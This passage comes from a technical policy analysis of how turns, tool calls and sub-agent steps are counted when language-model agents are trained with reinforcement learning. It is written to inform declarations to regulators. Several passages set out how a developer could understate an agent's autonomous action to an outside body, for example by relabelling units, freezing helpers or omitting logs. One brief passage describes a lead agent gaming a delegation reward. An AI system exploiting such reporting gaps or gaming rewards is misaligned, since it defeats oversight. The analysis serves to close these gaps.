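The unit that training software stores can also differ from the unit that receives credit. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training framework that records each round of interaction as a separate step, with what the model read, what it wrote, the feedback, the reward and what it read next. Developers can still assign credit to single tokens within a step. The model's next input doesn't have to contain the whole history, so a context reset changes what the model reads but leaves the earlier steps in the record.

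Cheng and colleagues compare six open-source frameworks. They classify the action as a token in veRL and slime, and as an interaction step in Agent Lightning and Agent-R1. AReaL and rLLM don't specify either one. Knowing which software a developer used isn't enough to tell which unit is the action, because other researchers build turn-based training on top of veRL.

Even token counts can be unreliable, because some systems save a rollout as text and convert it back into tokens for training. Cheng and colleagues warn that this second conversion can divide the text differently from the original, which changes the token count and can shift the boundaries between actions. A token count is reliable only if it comes from the tokens the model produced.

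### Renaming many actions as one

Reinforcement learning theory does not single out one size of action as correct. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) showed why in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, which introduced the options framework. An option is a way of behaving that an agent can select as if it were a single action. It consists of the states in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a condition for stopping. "Walk to the door" is an option made of many steps, and a single step is also an option, one that always stops after that step.

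A model's response fits this pattern because it starts when the model receives its input, continues token by token and stops when the response is complete. The lead's whole rollout also fits, since it starts with the request and stops when the lead delivers the briefing. A developer could treat the rollout as an option named "write the briefing" and describe the training as teaching the model to take one action.

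The framework's mathematics includes the number of small steps each option lasted, because the discount has to apply to every step. To remedy the problem, a developer who declares large actions should likewise have to state how many model calls each one contains.

Another reason not to use the largest unit is that it hides the decisions that a limit on autonomous action is meant to cover. If 40 model calls count as one action, the count leaves out every search result that the lead read and every decision it made in response. Counting a 500-token response as one action hides no reaction from the environment, because nothing from outside reaches the model while it is writing.

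Researchers who trained agents on Atari video games had an early version of this dispute. The games run at 60 frames per second, but researchers commonly used frame skipping, which lets the agent choose an input only once every few frames and repeats that input in between. If the agent chooses once every four frames, five minutes of play contain 18,000 frames but 4,500 decisions. The number of frames skipped also affects how well the agent plays, since longer skips make a game faster to learn but prevent quick reactions.

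Atari researchers also disagreed about when a training episode ends. Some ended it whenever the agent lost a life, and others waited until the game was over. Machado and colleagues (2018) reviewed this and other differences that made published scores hard to compare in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. Ending an episode at each lost life may teach an agent to avoid dying, but they noted evidence that it can also reduce the agent's performance, and recommended ending episodes only when the game is over. Atari researchers could settle on a common convention because they all used the same games. Developers of language-model agents use different tasks and software, so an outside body would have to supply the convention.

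### How agent toolkits define a turn

Developers often build agents with a toolkit that runs the loop of model calls and tool requests. The documentation of two major toolkits would let a developer easily quote an official definition for either a high or a low turn count.

OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to its toolkit, treats one run as one "application-level turn". A run includes every model call the agent makes until it reaches a final answer and has no more tool work to do. The turn continues even if one agent hands the task to another. If the run pauses for a person to approve an action, the guide advises developers to resume the same turn rather than start a new one.

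The same guide lists reaching a "max-turn limit" among the ways a run can fail, so a turn in this sense must be smaller than a run. OpenAI's documentation for the `max_turns` setting defines a turn as "one AI invocation", including any tool calls that result. The lead agent's work is one turn by the first definition and 40 by the second.

Another reason the larger unit is a poor measure of unsupervised action is that it ignores pauses for human approval. A run that pauses ten times for approval counts as one turn, even though the agent never went far without a person's consent, and so does a run that continues for hundreds of model calls without a pause. A regulator who wants to know how long an agent acts alone would need the number of model calls between human decisions.

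Anthropic explains its definition with the example of an agent that fixes failing software tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, then reports that the problem is fixed. The documentation counts this as four turns, three with tool calls and one with only text. The third turn contains two tool calls, the edit and the new test run.

Two versions of this documentation differ on the limit on turns. In the first, the developer should count each turn with tool calls and add one for the final text. In the second, Anthropic describes the limit as counting "tool-use turns only". The agent in the example would need a limit of four under the first version and three under the second. The versions also differ on whether the software emits a separate message for each tool call in the third turn or a single message for the whole turn, so counting messages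 instead of turns would give different totals for the same work.

Leaving the final answer out of the turn count hardly matters for a rollout of 40 model calls, but it could halve the count for training with many short rollouts. For example, a search followed by an answer is two turns if the answer counts and one if it doesn't.

### Counting turns for each trained model

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJet*, give a more precise set of definitions. AgentJet is training software from Alibaba that can train several models at once. It uses four units:

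- An episode is the complete execution of a task, such as solving a mathematics problem.
- A turn is one request to the model and the one response it returns, counted per trainable policy and not per agent.
- A message is a sequence of tokens between a start marker and an end marker, with a label for who produced it: the model, the user or the environment.
- A sample is a sequence of tokens that the software uses for a training update, with a record of which tokens the model wrote.

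The count in the running example depends on the phrase "per trainable policy". An agent is a role in the software, and several agents can use the same model. If the lead and its helpers all use the model under training, that policy has 140 turns. A developer who counted only the lead's requests would report 40.

This definition is useful to an outside body because the count comes from a server log. In AgentJet, the agent's software sends each request to a server that hosts the model, and the server records the request under its episode. Even if the agent's developer calls the whole run one turn, the server still records every request.

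A developer could get around this in two ways. The first is to give the helpers a separate model and train that too, as AgentJet allows. The declaration would then show 40 turns for one policy and 100 for the other, and if each country had its own model, no policy would have more than 40. The second is to run the helpers on a model that the developer doesn't train, in which case their 100 calls would not be counted. The declaration should therefore give the total number of model calls in the rollout as well as the number for each trained policy.

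The definition can also make training look longer than it was. Fu and colleagues note that a policy can accumulate many turns even when no agent makes more than one request. If 100 agents each answered one question, they would produce 100 turns but no long sequence of actions. The critical-steps measure for parallel sub-agents addresses this problem. A related difficulty arises in games where several players move at once.

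A developer can change how much a request covers. It could build a server that lets the model write, search and write again before returning anything, so that one request covers a whole investigation. A counting rule can prevent this by ending a model call whenever text that the model didn't write enters its input. Each of the lead's searches then separates the outputs before and after it, wherever the search runs.

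Samples would be a bad unit for a declaration because merging changes their number. Each request in a conversation repeats the earlier text, so AgentJet merges a shorter record into a longer one that begins with the same content. In one test, merging reduced model update time by a factor of 6.25 on average. If each request by the lead only adds to the previous one until a reset, its 40 turns merge into four samples, one for each segment. Each helper's 20 turns merge into one sample, so the 140 model calls produce nine samples in total.

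A change of setting could undo the merging. Some models' software removes earlier reasoning from the input when a new response begins, so the tokens no longer match even though the remaining text does. AgentJet merges such records if the developer sets it to compare text and keeps them apart if it is set to compare tokens. The setting is meant to balance speed against accuracy, but in the extreme case, comparing tokens would produce 140 samples from the same 140 calls, even though the agent had acted for just as long.

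### Turn limits and what the model learns

A count of turns is useful because the number of turns allowed can affect the model's behaviour. Wang and Ammanabrolu varied the number of steps an agent could take in TextWorld tasks with a shortest solution of four steps. After training, the agent succeeded 55% of the time with a limit of six steps, 73% with eight, 80% with twelve and 88% with sixteen. They describe the gains beyond eight steps as marginal, though 15 percentage points is considerable. The untrained model also improved as the limit rose, from 5% to 17%, so some of the increase came from having more steps in which to finish.

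On software repairs, the trained model scored 3% with a limit of 10 tool calls and 22% with a limit of 40, while the untrained model stayed at 3% or 4%. Wang and Ammanabrolu also raised the token limit from about 3,000 to 6,000, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the additional calls.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent performs with fewer turns than it had in training. They trained a small model on programming tasks with a limit of ten turns and gave it eight attempts at each test task. With all ten turns, the trained model solved 59.0% of tasks at least once, compared with 48.3% for the untrained model. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 29.2%, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model.

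Training improved the model's ability to recover from mistakes more than it improved the quality of each step. When Zhu and colleagues placed both models in the same situations, the trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of programming cases, but in 67.3% of situations that followed a deliberate error. This is direct evidence that training with a generous turn limit can prepare an agent for long independent work.

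The limit alone still doesn't describe the training. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version in which each group of attempts had a turn limit drawn at random from ten levels, from 10% to 100% of the maximum. The instructions included the number of turns left. This version solved 38.1% of the programming tasks with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all ten. A declaration would describe both versions as "at most ten turns", although the average limit in the second was 5.5.

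A declaration would need to state the range of turn limits the developer used, how often it used each, whether the model could see the limit, and how many turns the rollouts actually took. It would also need to describe the task, because the amount of work in a turn varies between tasks. Zhu and colleagues allowed 70 turns in FrozenLake, a game of moving across a grid, and ten in the programming tasks, where one turn can contain an entire program.

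## What counts as one tool call

A developer can count tool calls at several stages between the model's request and the returned result. The totals differ by stage because one request can set off hundreds of operations or none.

In the medicines briefing, the lead agent writes 60 requests, and all the agents together write 160. The script's 200 searches bring the total to 360. A developer could truthfully declare any of these figures as the number of tool calls in the rollout.

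### Four possible definitions

The simplest definition counts each request that the model writes in a fixed format, typically a tool's name followed by its inputs. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for very large models, rewards a model for writing such requests correctly. The model writes either text or a list of requests. The software compares the list with a correct one and gives partial credit for the right tool names, parameters and values. It has to separate the requests to score them, so counting them takes no extra work.

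However, this reward depends only on what the model wrote. A developer could calculate it without running any tool, and the count would then include calls that never took place. The definition also leaves out tools that the model uses by writing code. In *Tool-R1* (2025), the policy writes Python programs that can use external tools, standard libraries and custom functions, so there is no fixed-format request for each tool. Where fixed formats do exist, they differ between providers (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), so an outside body would need to know each one.

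Counting program executions would exclude requests that nothing acted on, but it is hard to decide where one program ends. The briefing contains one tool call, the script, if "program execution" covers only code that a model wrote, and 360 if it covers every operation that software carries out on a model's behalf. Both definitions exclude requests that a person answers, such as a question to a pharmacist about a shortage.

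Developers usually run a model's code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. A regulator concerned with effects on the world might count only messages that leave the sandbox. This is close to Osogami's suggestion to count requests to other software and dealings with people. This rule suits agents in use better than agents in training, because developers often train on substitutes for the real world. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *ZeroSearch* that several methods for training search agents usually rely on a fixed local collection of text, such as Wikipedia. A model trained this way may never send a message out of the sandbox, but it learns to write searches that could later go to the open internet.

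The remaining candidate definition counts one tool call each time text the policy did not write enters its context window. The counting rule for turns uses the same boundary to mark the end of a model call. This definition covers anything that could change what the policy does next, regardless of the request's format. However, it excludes actions that return nothing and includes text unrelated to tools, such as a user's reply.

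The table shows how the definitions apply to the briefing, assuming that the helpers run inside the developer's sandbox and that the script's searches go to the internet, as does every request except the five that start helpers and the one that runs the script.

| What counts as a tool call | Lead agent alone | Lead and helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Request in a fixed format | 60 | 160 |
| Execution of code that a model wrote | 1 | 1 |
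| Any operation that software carries out | 260 | 360 |
| Message that leaves the sandbox | 254 | 354 |
| Point at which outside text enters the context window | 39 at most | 134 at most |

The figures in the last row are low because results that arrive together count once. The lead's 40 model calls have 39 gaps between them, and each helper's 20 calls have 19. The sandbox figures are the easiest to change. If the developer copied the medicines database into the sandbox before training, the 200 searches would no longer count as messages leaving it, even though the script would do the same work.

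### Code that runs in the middle of a thought

A policy can use a tool without finishing its response. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, trained a language model to solve competition mathematics by running code while it reasons. Each attempt goes through these steps:

1. The policy reasons in words and then writes a program between two tags.
2. When the closing tag appears, the software pauses the policy and runs the program in a sandbox.
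3. The software inserts the program's output, or its error message, between another pair of tags.
4. The policy continues from the inserted text until it writes another program or gives a final answer.

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The training update excludes the text that the software inserted.

At each pause, the software saves the results of the model's processing so that it only has to process the new text when the policy resumes. The finished record reads as one long response, and a developer could report it as a single turn. Under the rule that outside text ends a model call, however, each program output starts a new call.

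After 400 training steps with this method, the policy scored 67.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 40.0% for a version trained without code for 1,080 steps. The average response shrank from roughly 10,000 tokens to 6,000 during training, while the share of responses containing code rose to nearly 98% and the code in them became almost five times as long. The policy had learned to hand more of its work to the interpreter, but a declaration in tokens would suggest that it had learned to do less.

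*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) uses a similar loop and limits how many programs can run in "a single response generation". Once the policy reaches the limit, the software ignores any further programs and the policy has to continue in words. The default limit is one. If a policy writes three programs under this setting, it has made three requests, but the software has run one program, no message has left the sandbox, and outside text has entered the context once. A developer who declared "at most one tool call" would be counting executions, and readers would not learn about the other two requests.

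The limit was meant to save training time. An average training step took 118 seconds with no tool calls, 237 with a limit of one and 288 with a limit of two. Raising the limit from one to two improved average accuracy by about two percentage points. Developers therefore choose the limit for practical reasons and already have it in their settings, but it gives only the maximum number of executions, not how many took place.

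### The trace left by excluded text

In the policy-gradient formula, a program's output belongs in c_t, the text the policy has read, not among the policy's outputs. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* that such tokens "enter the context but receive no probability". If the software treated them as the policy's outputs, a high reward would train the policy to write the interpreter's answers itself. Li and colleagues exclude them so that the policy learns general ways of reasoning instead of memorising particular results.

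To exclude them, the training software keeps a loss mask, a list with one entry for each token. The entry is 1 if the token contributes to the update and 0 if it does not. Here is a mask for an invented mathematics problem in which the policy runs two programs and the second one fails:

| Stretch of text | Tokens | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | 300 | 0 |
| Reasoning and the first program | 400 | 1 |
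| Output of the first program | 20 | 0 |
| Reasoning and the second program | 250 | 1 |
| Error message | 15 | 0 |
| Reasoning and the answer | 500 | 1 |

An outside body can count the stretches of zeros in the mask after the policy's first token. There are two, one for each program. The developer may call the whole record one response, one action or one step, but the count stays the same because the update requires both stretches. The outside body doesn't need to know which tags or tool names the developer used.

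A tool call should count even if the program it runs fails. ReTool and ToRL both return error messages to the policy so that it can correct its code, and a policy that learns to recover from errors has learned to keep going for longer. Counting only successful calls would leave out part of that behaviour.

A developer could remove the mask to hide tool use, but the policy would then learn to imitate its tools' output. ReTool, ToRL and ZeroSearch all give training stability as a reason for masking, so the developer's model would probably be worse without it.

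A mask alone doesn't show where the excluded text came from. If the software also labels each block with its source, as Fu and colleagues' AgentJet does, an outside body can tell a tool's result from a user's reply. It may also be able to separate results that arrive together, which the mask alone would show as one continuous run of zeros.

### Many requests behind one result

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a script that calls the tools. In one example, the model must find which team members exceeded their travel budget. With direct calls, the model would request the expenses of each of 20 people and read more than 2,000 items. With a script, the software fetches the expenses and compares them with the budgets, and the model reads only the names and totals of the two or three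 people who overspent. If a developer trained a policy on the scripted version of this task, the loss mask would exclude one short stretch of text for more than 20 tool calls.

The platform itself does record each call. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Programmatic tool calling*, the script pauses whenever it calls one of the customer's tools. The platform then sends a separate request to the customer's software, which returns the result to the script. Each request has a `caller` field that identifies the script behind it, and each counts separately towards the customer's request limit.

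For the briefing, such a log would contain 200 requests that all point to the same script, while the mask would contain one stretch for the script's final result. The log covers only tools that the platform manages, so it would have no entries for a script that reached the database through its own network connection.

Researchers already train agents to act by writing code. Su and colleagues trained agents on AppWorld, a test set built around simulated apps, where an action is typically a block of code and the observation is its output. In one of their examples, an agent fetches a list of music recommendations, counts the artists and submits the most frequent one in two turns. It is hard to tell from the number of turns how many requests the code made.

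Whether a declaration should include the script's 200 searches depends on what the number is for. The policy decided once to run the script and received one result. The first search's results could not change how the policy wrote the second search, because the script was already complete. The script therefore adds one output to the credit span, however many searches it makes.

Anthropic's guidance supports treating the searches as different from direct calls. It recommends scripts for looking up many items and advises against them when each call depends on the model's reasoning about the previous result. In Anthropic's tests on simulated customer service, where the model makes one or two calls at a time in sequence, scripts left scores unchanged and raised costs by about 8%. This suggests that scripts mostly replace calls that don't require the model to reason about one result before making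 the next call.

A script can still contain decisions that the model made in advance. One example in the documentation checks a series of servers and stops at the first healthy one. Another reads a file in full if it is small and requests a summary if it is large. If the tool placed orders instead of looking up medicines, 200 calls would mean 200 orders, whether or not the model read each confirmation. A limit on what an agent may do to the world must therefore count every operation. A declaration should give both the number of times outside text entered the context and the number of operations that software carried out. For all the agents working on the briefing, those figures are at most 134 and 360.

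Several direct calls can also return together. Anthropic's *Tool reference* explains that when the model controls a computer or a browser, it can request several actions in one turn, and the customer's software runs them in order as a batch. A model might click on a field, type a name and press a button before it receives another picture of the screen, so it takes three actions but can react only once.

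### When another model plays the tool

A tool can itself be a model. The model may be a sub-agent with tools of its own, or it may only answer requests. ZeroSearch uses the second kind in place of a search engine, because training a search agent can take hundreds of thousands of searches and commercial search engines charge for them.

Sun and colleagues first recorded a language model's interactions with a real search engine. A language model then judged whether each retrieved document was sufficient to answer the query. They trained a simulator on these examples so that it could produce either useful or unhelpful documents on demand. The simulator's instructions also included the question the policy was trying to answer and the correct answer.

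During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a query and the simulator replies with five documents of about 30 words each. The simulator's parameters stay fixed, and the loss mask excludes its text. To make the task harder over time, the software raises the probability of unhelpful documents according to

p = p_s + (p_e − p_s) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

where p_s and p_e are the starting and final probabilities, i is the current training step and m is the total number of steps. Halfway through training, 4^(1/2) is 2, so the probability has moved only a third of the way to its final value. Most of the increase comes in the second half, after the policy has learned the basics of the task.

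Sun and colleagues report that a simulator with 7 billion parameters trained the policy about as well as a real search engine did, and that one with 14 billion did better. The simulator's instructions contained the correct answer, an advantage no search engine has. That could have made training easier, but it doesn't invalidate the test results, because all the tests used Google, where the policy had no such help.

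If only messages leaving the sandbox counted as tool calls, this training would have involved none, even though it taught the policy to use a search engine. The other definitions give the same count with the simulator as with Google, because the policy still writes a request, software still passes it on and outside text still enters the context. This is a strong reason not to use the sandbox definition for training, whatever its merits for deployed agents.

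### When the policy imitates the tool

In *SSRL* (Self-Search Reinforcement Learning), Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the second model as well. They instruct the policy to reason, write a search query and then write the search results itself, between tags that would normally contain a search engine's reply. The policy produces the whole sequence in one uninterrupted response, drawing on what it learned in earlier training.

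The reward covers both the answer and the format:

| | Correct format | Incorrect format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Incorrect answer | 0.1 | 0 |

A policy that answers wrongly can still receive a small reward for imitating a search. Its response contains requests in a fixed format, but no software carries them out, no message leaves the sandbox and no outside text comes in.

After training, Fan and colleagues replaced the self-written results with real ones from Google or a local collection of text. The table gives average scores on six sets of questions. For the middle column of scores, they replaced at most three results per question.

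| Model | Self-written results | Up to three real results | All results real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2% | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2% | 47.9% | 46.8% |

Three of the four models did better with real search results, although none had received any during this training. Llama-3.1-8B did worse, which Fan and colleagues suggest may be due to differences between real search results and the text the model had written for itself. The models averaged between two and three searches per question when all the results were real, so the experiment doesn't establish that longer sequences of tool use would transfer in the same way.

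Even so, a developer could truthfully declare that training involved no tool calls and still produce a model that had learned to search, by training the policy to write requests in a tool's format when no tool was there to answer. Of the definitions, only counting requests in a fixed format would detect this. The developer should therefore state on a separate line of the declaration whether it trained the policy this way.

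In SSRL, Fan and colleagues excluded the results that the model had written itself from the update and found that this improved performance. The mask therefore contains stretches of zeros where no outside text entered, and counting each stretch as a tool call would overstate the number of calls.

In another of their experiments, a frozen copy of the starting policy wrote the search results in place of the policy under training. Rewards stagnated or fell sharply after about 100 training steps, and the average score of Llama-3.2-3B was 21.9% instead of 35.2%. Because the frozen copy was a separate model, its text did come from outside. The mask excludes the search results in both versions, so it can't be used to tell which model wrote them.

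Labels for what produced each block would distinguish the two cases if they record the actual source and not just the tags around the text. Server logs would also help, because in ordinary SSRL one request to the policy produces the whole response, while a separate model needs its own request. An excluded stretch should therefore count as a tool result only if something other than the policy's uninterrupted response produced it.

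### Existing standards for recording tool calls

Software companies already need to know which tools their agents use, if only to find faults. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides common formats for recording what software does. Its basic record is a span, which describes one operation from start to finish and can belong to a larger parent span. The project is developing conventions for the spans that AI systems produce.

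These conventions record a request for a tool call separately from its execution. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one type of span for a call to a model that "generates a response or requests a tool call". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists separate types for executing a tool, invoking an agent and running a workflow. Because spans can nest, a log can place a tool call under the operation that started it. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, tells developers in its documentation to pass the error status of a failed tool call up to the parent span.

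For the briefing, a complete log would have 140 model-call spans. It would also have 160 tool-execution spans if the developer recorded only what the models requested, or 360 if it also recorded each of the script's searches. In the larger log, the 200 searches could be nested under the script's span, so a reader could recover either total. But the developer decides which operations to record, and a log with 160 tool-execution spans might look complete to an outsider.

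The conventions, which OpenTelemetry labels "Development", are also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.41 began to require the tool's name in the name of a tool-execution span and split agent invocation into two types. OpenTelemetry also says that existing software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep using the same version by default. Two developers could therefore follow the conventions correctly and produce logs that count different things under the same name.

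The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools. The application sends a server the name of a tool and its inputs, and the server returns a result. One application may use many servers. In an example from Anthropic, five servers, including GitHub and Slack, offer 58 tools in total.

An MCP call is a clear unit because it has one request and one reply, but counting only MCP calls would leave out every tool that an application reaches in another way, such as a built-in code interpreter. On Anthropic's platform, for example, scripts can't call tools that come through its MCP connector, so the count would miss all 200 of the script's searches. The count also wouldn't measure how much work the server did, since one request to a research service could lead to thousands of searches and return a single result.

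OpenTelemetry is therefore the better starting point for a reporting standard, since its spans can record both a script and the calls inside it. An outside body would have to specify which version to use and require a span for every operation that a script starts. It would also have to require developers to mark which results entered the policy's context window, because a record that a tool ran doesn't show that the policy received the result.

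## Parallel and nested sub-agents

When the lead agent in the medicines briefing starts a helper, the request looks like any other tool call because the lead sends text and later receives text back. In between, the helper reads results and makes its own decisions, possibly at the same time as several other helpers. The briefing takes 40 turns if only the lead's turns are counted, 60 along the longest chain of work, and 140 across all the agents.

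### How a lead agent delegates work

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a typical arrangement. The lead agent has two tools for delegating work. One creates a helper from a name and a set of standing instructions that define its role. The other sends a task to a helper the lead has already created. The lead can start several helpers at once, and according to the tool's description, each "will return a single message back to you" (the lead).

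Each helper can search and browse, but it sends the lead only the results relevant to the task. In the briefing, the lead would read five messages that took 100 model calls to produce. A count based on the text in the lead's context window would miss nearly all of that work.

A lead can also choose which model a helper runs on. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various models manage a team of agents. For each helper, the lead specified a role, a set of tools, the text of the subtask and a model, which it chose from a pool that included models from several companies. If a developer trained a lead this way, some model calls would run on another company's servers, and the developer's own server log would omit them.

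Helpers may also exchange text with one another. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which helpers post findings to a shared board. For each task, the lead decides whether the helper may read the board or only post to it. Keeping some helpers from reading it is meant to stop the team from settling too early on a wrong answer. However, in 14.8% of the isolated browsing tasks, the lead's instructions named a candidate answer that was already on the board, so one helper's finding can still reach another through the lead. In the briefing, the five helpers run side by side with no shared board, so they can't affect one another, though all of them can affect the final grade.

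### Training the lead in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot calls its method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. The developer prepares tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time within the step limit, such as searching many independent sources. The instructions don't tell the lead to use helpers.
2. The lead works on a task. At each stage, it either uses a tool itself or starts a group of helpers.
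3. The helpers run on fixed copies of the model, saved partway through training. To save computation, Moonshot started with small helper models and later switched to larger ones.
4. The software passes the helpers' results to the lead as observations, just as it would pass on search results.
5. A grader scores the finished rollout, and the training procedure subtracts the average reward of the group of attempts at the same task.
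6. The update reinforces or discourages the lead's outputs only.

Moonshot froze the helpers because it is hard to judge each one from a single grade. Some of the five helpers may have done poor work on a good briefing, or good work on a bad one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on training teams of agents, describes the same problem more generally. When a single reward applies equally to every decision, a longer record makes it harder to identify what any one decision contributed.

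The lead's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards the lead for starting helpers, and r_finish rewards it according to how many helpers complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

Each of the two temporary terms prevents a different failure. Without r_parallel, the lead may end up doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". If r_parallel were the only temporary term, the lead could earn reward by starting many helpers with no useful work to do. Suppose the final answer is wrong, each term ranges from 0 to 1, and both weights are 0.2. A lead that worked alone earns 0. A lead that earned the full r_parallel gets 0.2 if none of its helpers finished and 0.4 if they all did. All three leads earn 0 once the weights reach zero.

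A declaration that described only the reward in use at the end of training would omit the period when Moonshot directly rewarded delegation. The lead agent's use of parallel helpers and its accuracy both increased during training, so the declaration should include temporary rewards and when they applied.

### Critical steps

Moonshot limited rollouts by a measure it calls critical steps:

critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

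The sum runs over the stages of the task. In each stage, S_main is the number of steps the lead takes, usually one, and max S_sub is the largest number of steps taken by any helper the lead started in that stage, or zero if it started none.

The table applies the formula to the briefing, counting each model call as one step. It assumes that the lead started all five helpers in a single call.

| Count | Calculation | Total |
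|---|---|---|
| Lead's turns | 40 | 40 |
| Critical steps | 39 + (1 + 20) | 60 |
| All model calls | 40 + 5 × 20 | 140 |

The meaning of "step" is open to dispute. *Kimi K2.5* counts "tool invocations and environment interactions" as steps when it describes its test limits. If every tool request in the briefing counted as a step, the lead would have 60 steps, and there would be 80 critical steps and 160 steps in total.

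Critical steps are a good approximation of elapsed time. Five sub-agents working at once take about as long as the slowest of them, and the lead agent can't continue until that one reports. Moonshot treats the two measures as almost interchangeable. On a test that required broad searching, the technical report says execution time fell by a factor of 3 to 4.5, and the announcement on the Kimi website gives the same range for critical steps.

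The approximation is weaker when steps take different amounts of time. A model call that waits for 200 database searches counts the same as one that loads a single page. Running more helpers also doesn't guarantee a faster result. Gao and colleagues measured speedup as the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash had the largest speedup with a moderate number.

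The formula also assumes that the lead waits for a whole group to finish before moving on. In ArcticSwarm, helpers can take the next task from a queue as they become free, so the work doesn't divide neatly into stages. The equivalent measure would be the longest chain of calls in which each had to wait for the one before it.

Critical steps are a badly misleading measure of total autonomous work. If the lead started 100 helpers instead of five, and each still made 20 calls, the briefing would still have 60 critical steps, but total model calls would rise from 140 to 2,040. A developer could keep adding helpers without raising the critical-step count, as long as none took longer than the slowest one already running.

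Moonshot chose the measure partly for this reason. Its announcement describes the limit as a way to "force parallel strategies to emerge", since a lead agent that divides the work can do more within the same number of critical steps. A regulator who capped critical steps would give developers the same incentive to train agents that manage large teams.

Critical steps are still useful to a regulator because they measure the longest chain of model calls in which each call can respond to the results of the one before. In the briefing, no such chain is longer than 60 calls. A declaration should give both the number of critical steps and the total.

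### What the reported maximums count

According to Moonshot's announcement, Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents. The announcement also gives a maximum of 1,500, which it calls "tool calls" in one place and "coordinated steps" in another. These quantities can differ. For example, the agents in the briefing make 160 tool requests in 140 model calls.

The most natural reading is that 1,500 is a total for all the agents. If 100 helpers shared that total, each would take about 15 steps on average, fewer than a helper in the briefing. But 1,500 could also be a count of critical steps. When Moonshot tested the model on BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions, it allowed the lead 15 steps and each helper 100. If each of the lead's steps started a group of helpers that each used all 100 steps, the rollout would have 15 × 101 = 1,515 critical steps. With 100 helpers in all, it would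 have 10,015 steps in total.

Zhang reports 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for the next version, Kimi K2.6. If both versions' figures are totals for a single task, the number of sub-agents tripled while the average number of steps per sub-agent fell from 15 to about 13. The increase in total steps would then have come from using more sub-agents, not from each one working for longer.

Zhang treats the K2.6 figures as Moonshot's claims about the deployed product, not as evidence of how the company trained it. A model can manage more sub-agents in use than it did in training, so a training declaration needs figures from the training rollouts. K2.6 also came with a preview of coordination between agents from different vendors. When agents are coordinated this way, there may be no single company with a record of all the steps.

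Less is public about other developers. Zhang considers Kimi the clearest public example of a developer training a lead agent to coordinate other agents. OpenAI and Anthropic describe parallel agents in their coding products, and Anthropic has described using 16 copies of Claude to build a C compiler. But in the material Zhang reviewed, neither company discloses whether it used reinforcement learning to teach its models this kind of coordination. A declaration should therefore state explicitly whether the developer trained the model to delegate and how many sub-agents the model had in those rollouts.

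### Frozen and trained helpers

A frozen helper's outputs can affect the final reward but receive no update from it, so they belong to the causal span but not the credit span. The briefing's credit span is 40 model calls if the helpers are frozen and 140 if the final reward trains them too. Its causal span is 140 calls in both cases. A developer could also grade each helper separately and use that grade only to update that helper. Each separate grade would then have a credit span of 20 calls.

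The span a regulator needs depends on what it wants to control. Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that learn in training to pursue reward over long periods. The credit span is the more direct measure for that concern because it measures how long a stretch of behaviour a reward reinforced. Training didn't change the frozen helpers' behaviour, so including their calls would overstate that length.

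A regulator who wants to limit how much agents do without a human, as Osogami proposes, should use the causal span. A helper that contacts a supplier affects the supplier in the same way whether or not the developer later updates the helper's model.

If a form could include only one of the two spans, the causal span would be the safer choice, because a developer could reduce the credit span by moving work from the lead to frozen helpers, even if the agents did as much work as before. Existing systems already divide work this way. The lead in ArcticSwarm never searches, and in Moonshot's BrowseComp test, the lead's step limit was less than a sixth of each helper's. A developer who trained only the lead under the BrowseComp limits could declare a credit span of at most 15 steps.

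Neither span covers the training that gave the frozen helpers their skills. In Kimi K2.5, the helpers were earlier, partly trained versions of the same model. The declaration should identify the version of each frozen helper and refer to the figures for the training that produced it. Otherwise, a developer could train a helper on long tasks, freeze it, and present the lead's later training as short.

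How training software divides the work also affects the count. In Moonshot's software, each agent task can start further rollouts for its subtasks. A developer who reported these rollouts separately could describe the briefing as six rollouts, the longest with 40 model calls and the average with about 23. *Kimi K2.5* avoids this in its formula by treating the helpers' work as stages of a single episode. A counting rule should do the same whenever a helper's result can affect the reward of the agent that started it.

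Helpers should count whether or not they were useful, just as useless searches count towards the credit span. A record shows what happened after the lead started a helper, but not what would have happened if the lead had continued alone from that point. Zhang points out that estimating the difference between the two outcomes requires examples of both choices from comparable situations, or further assumptions.

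### Caps on nested agents

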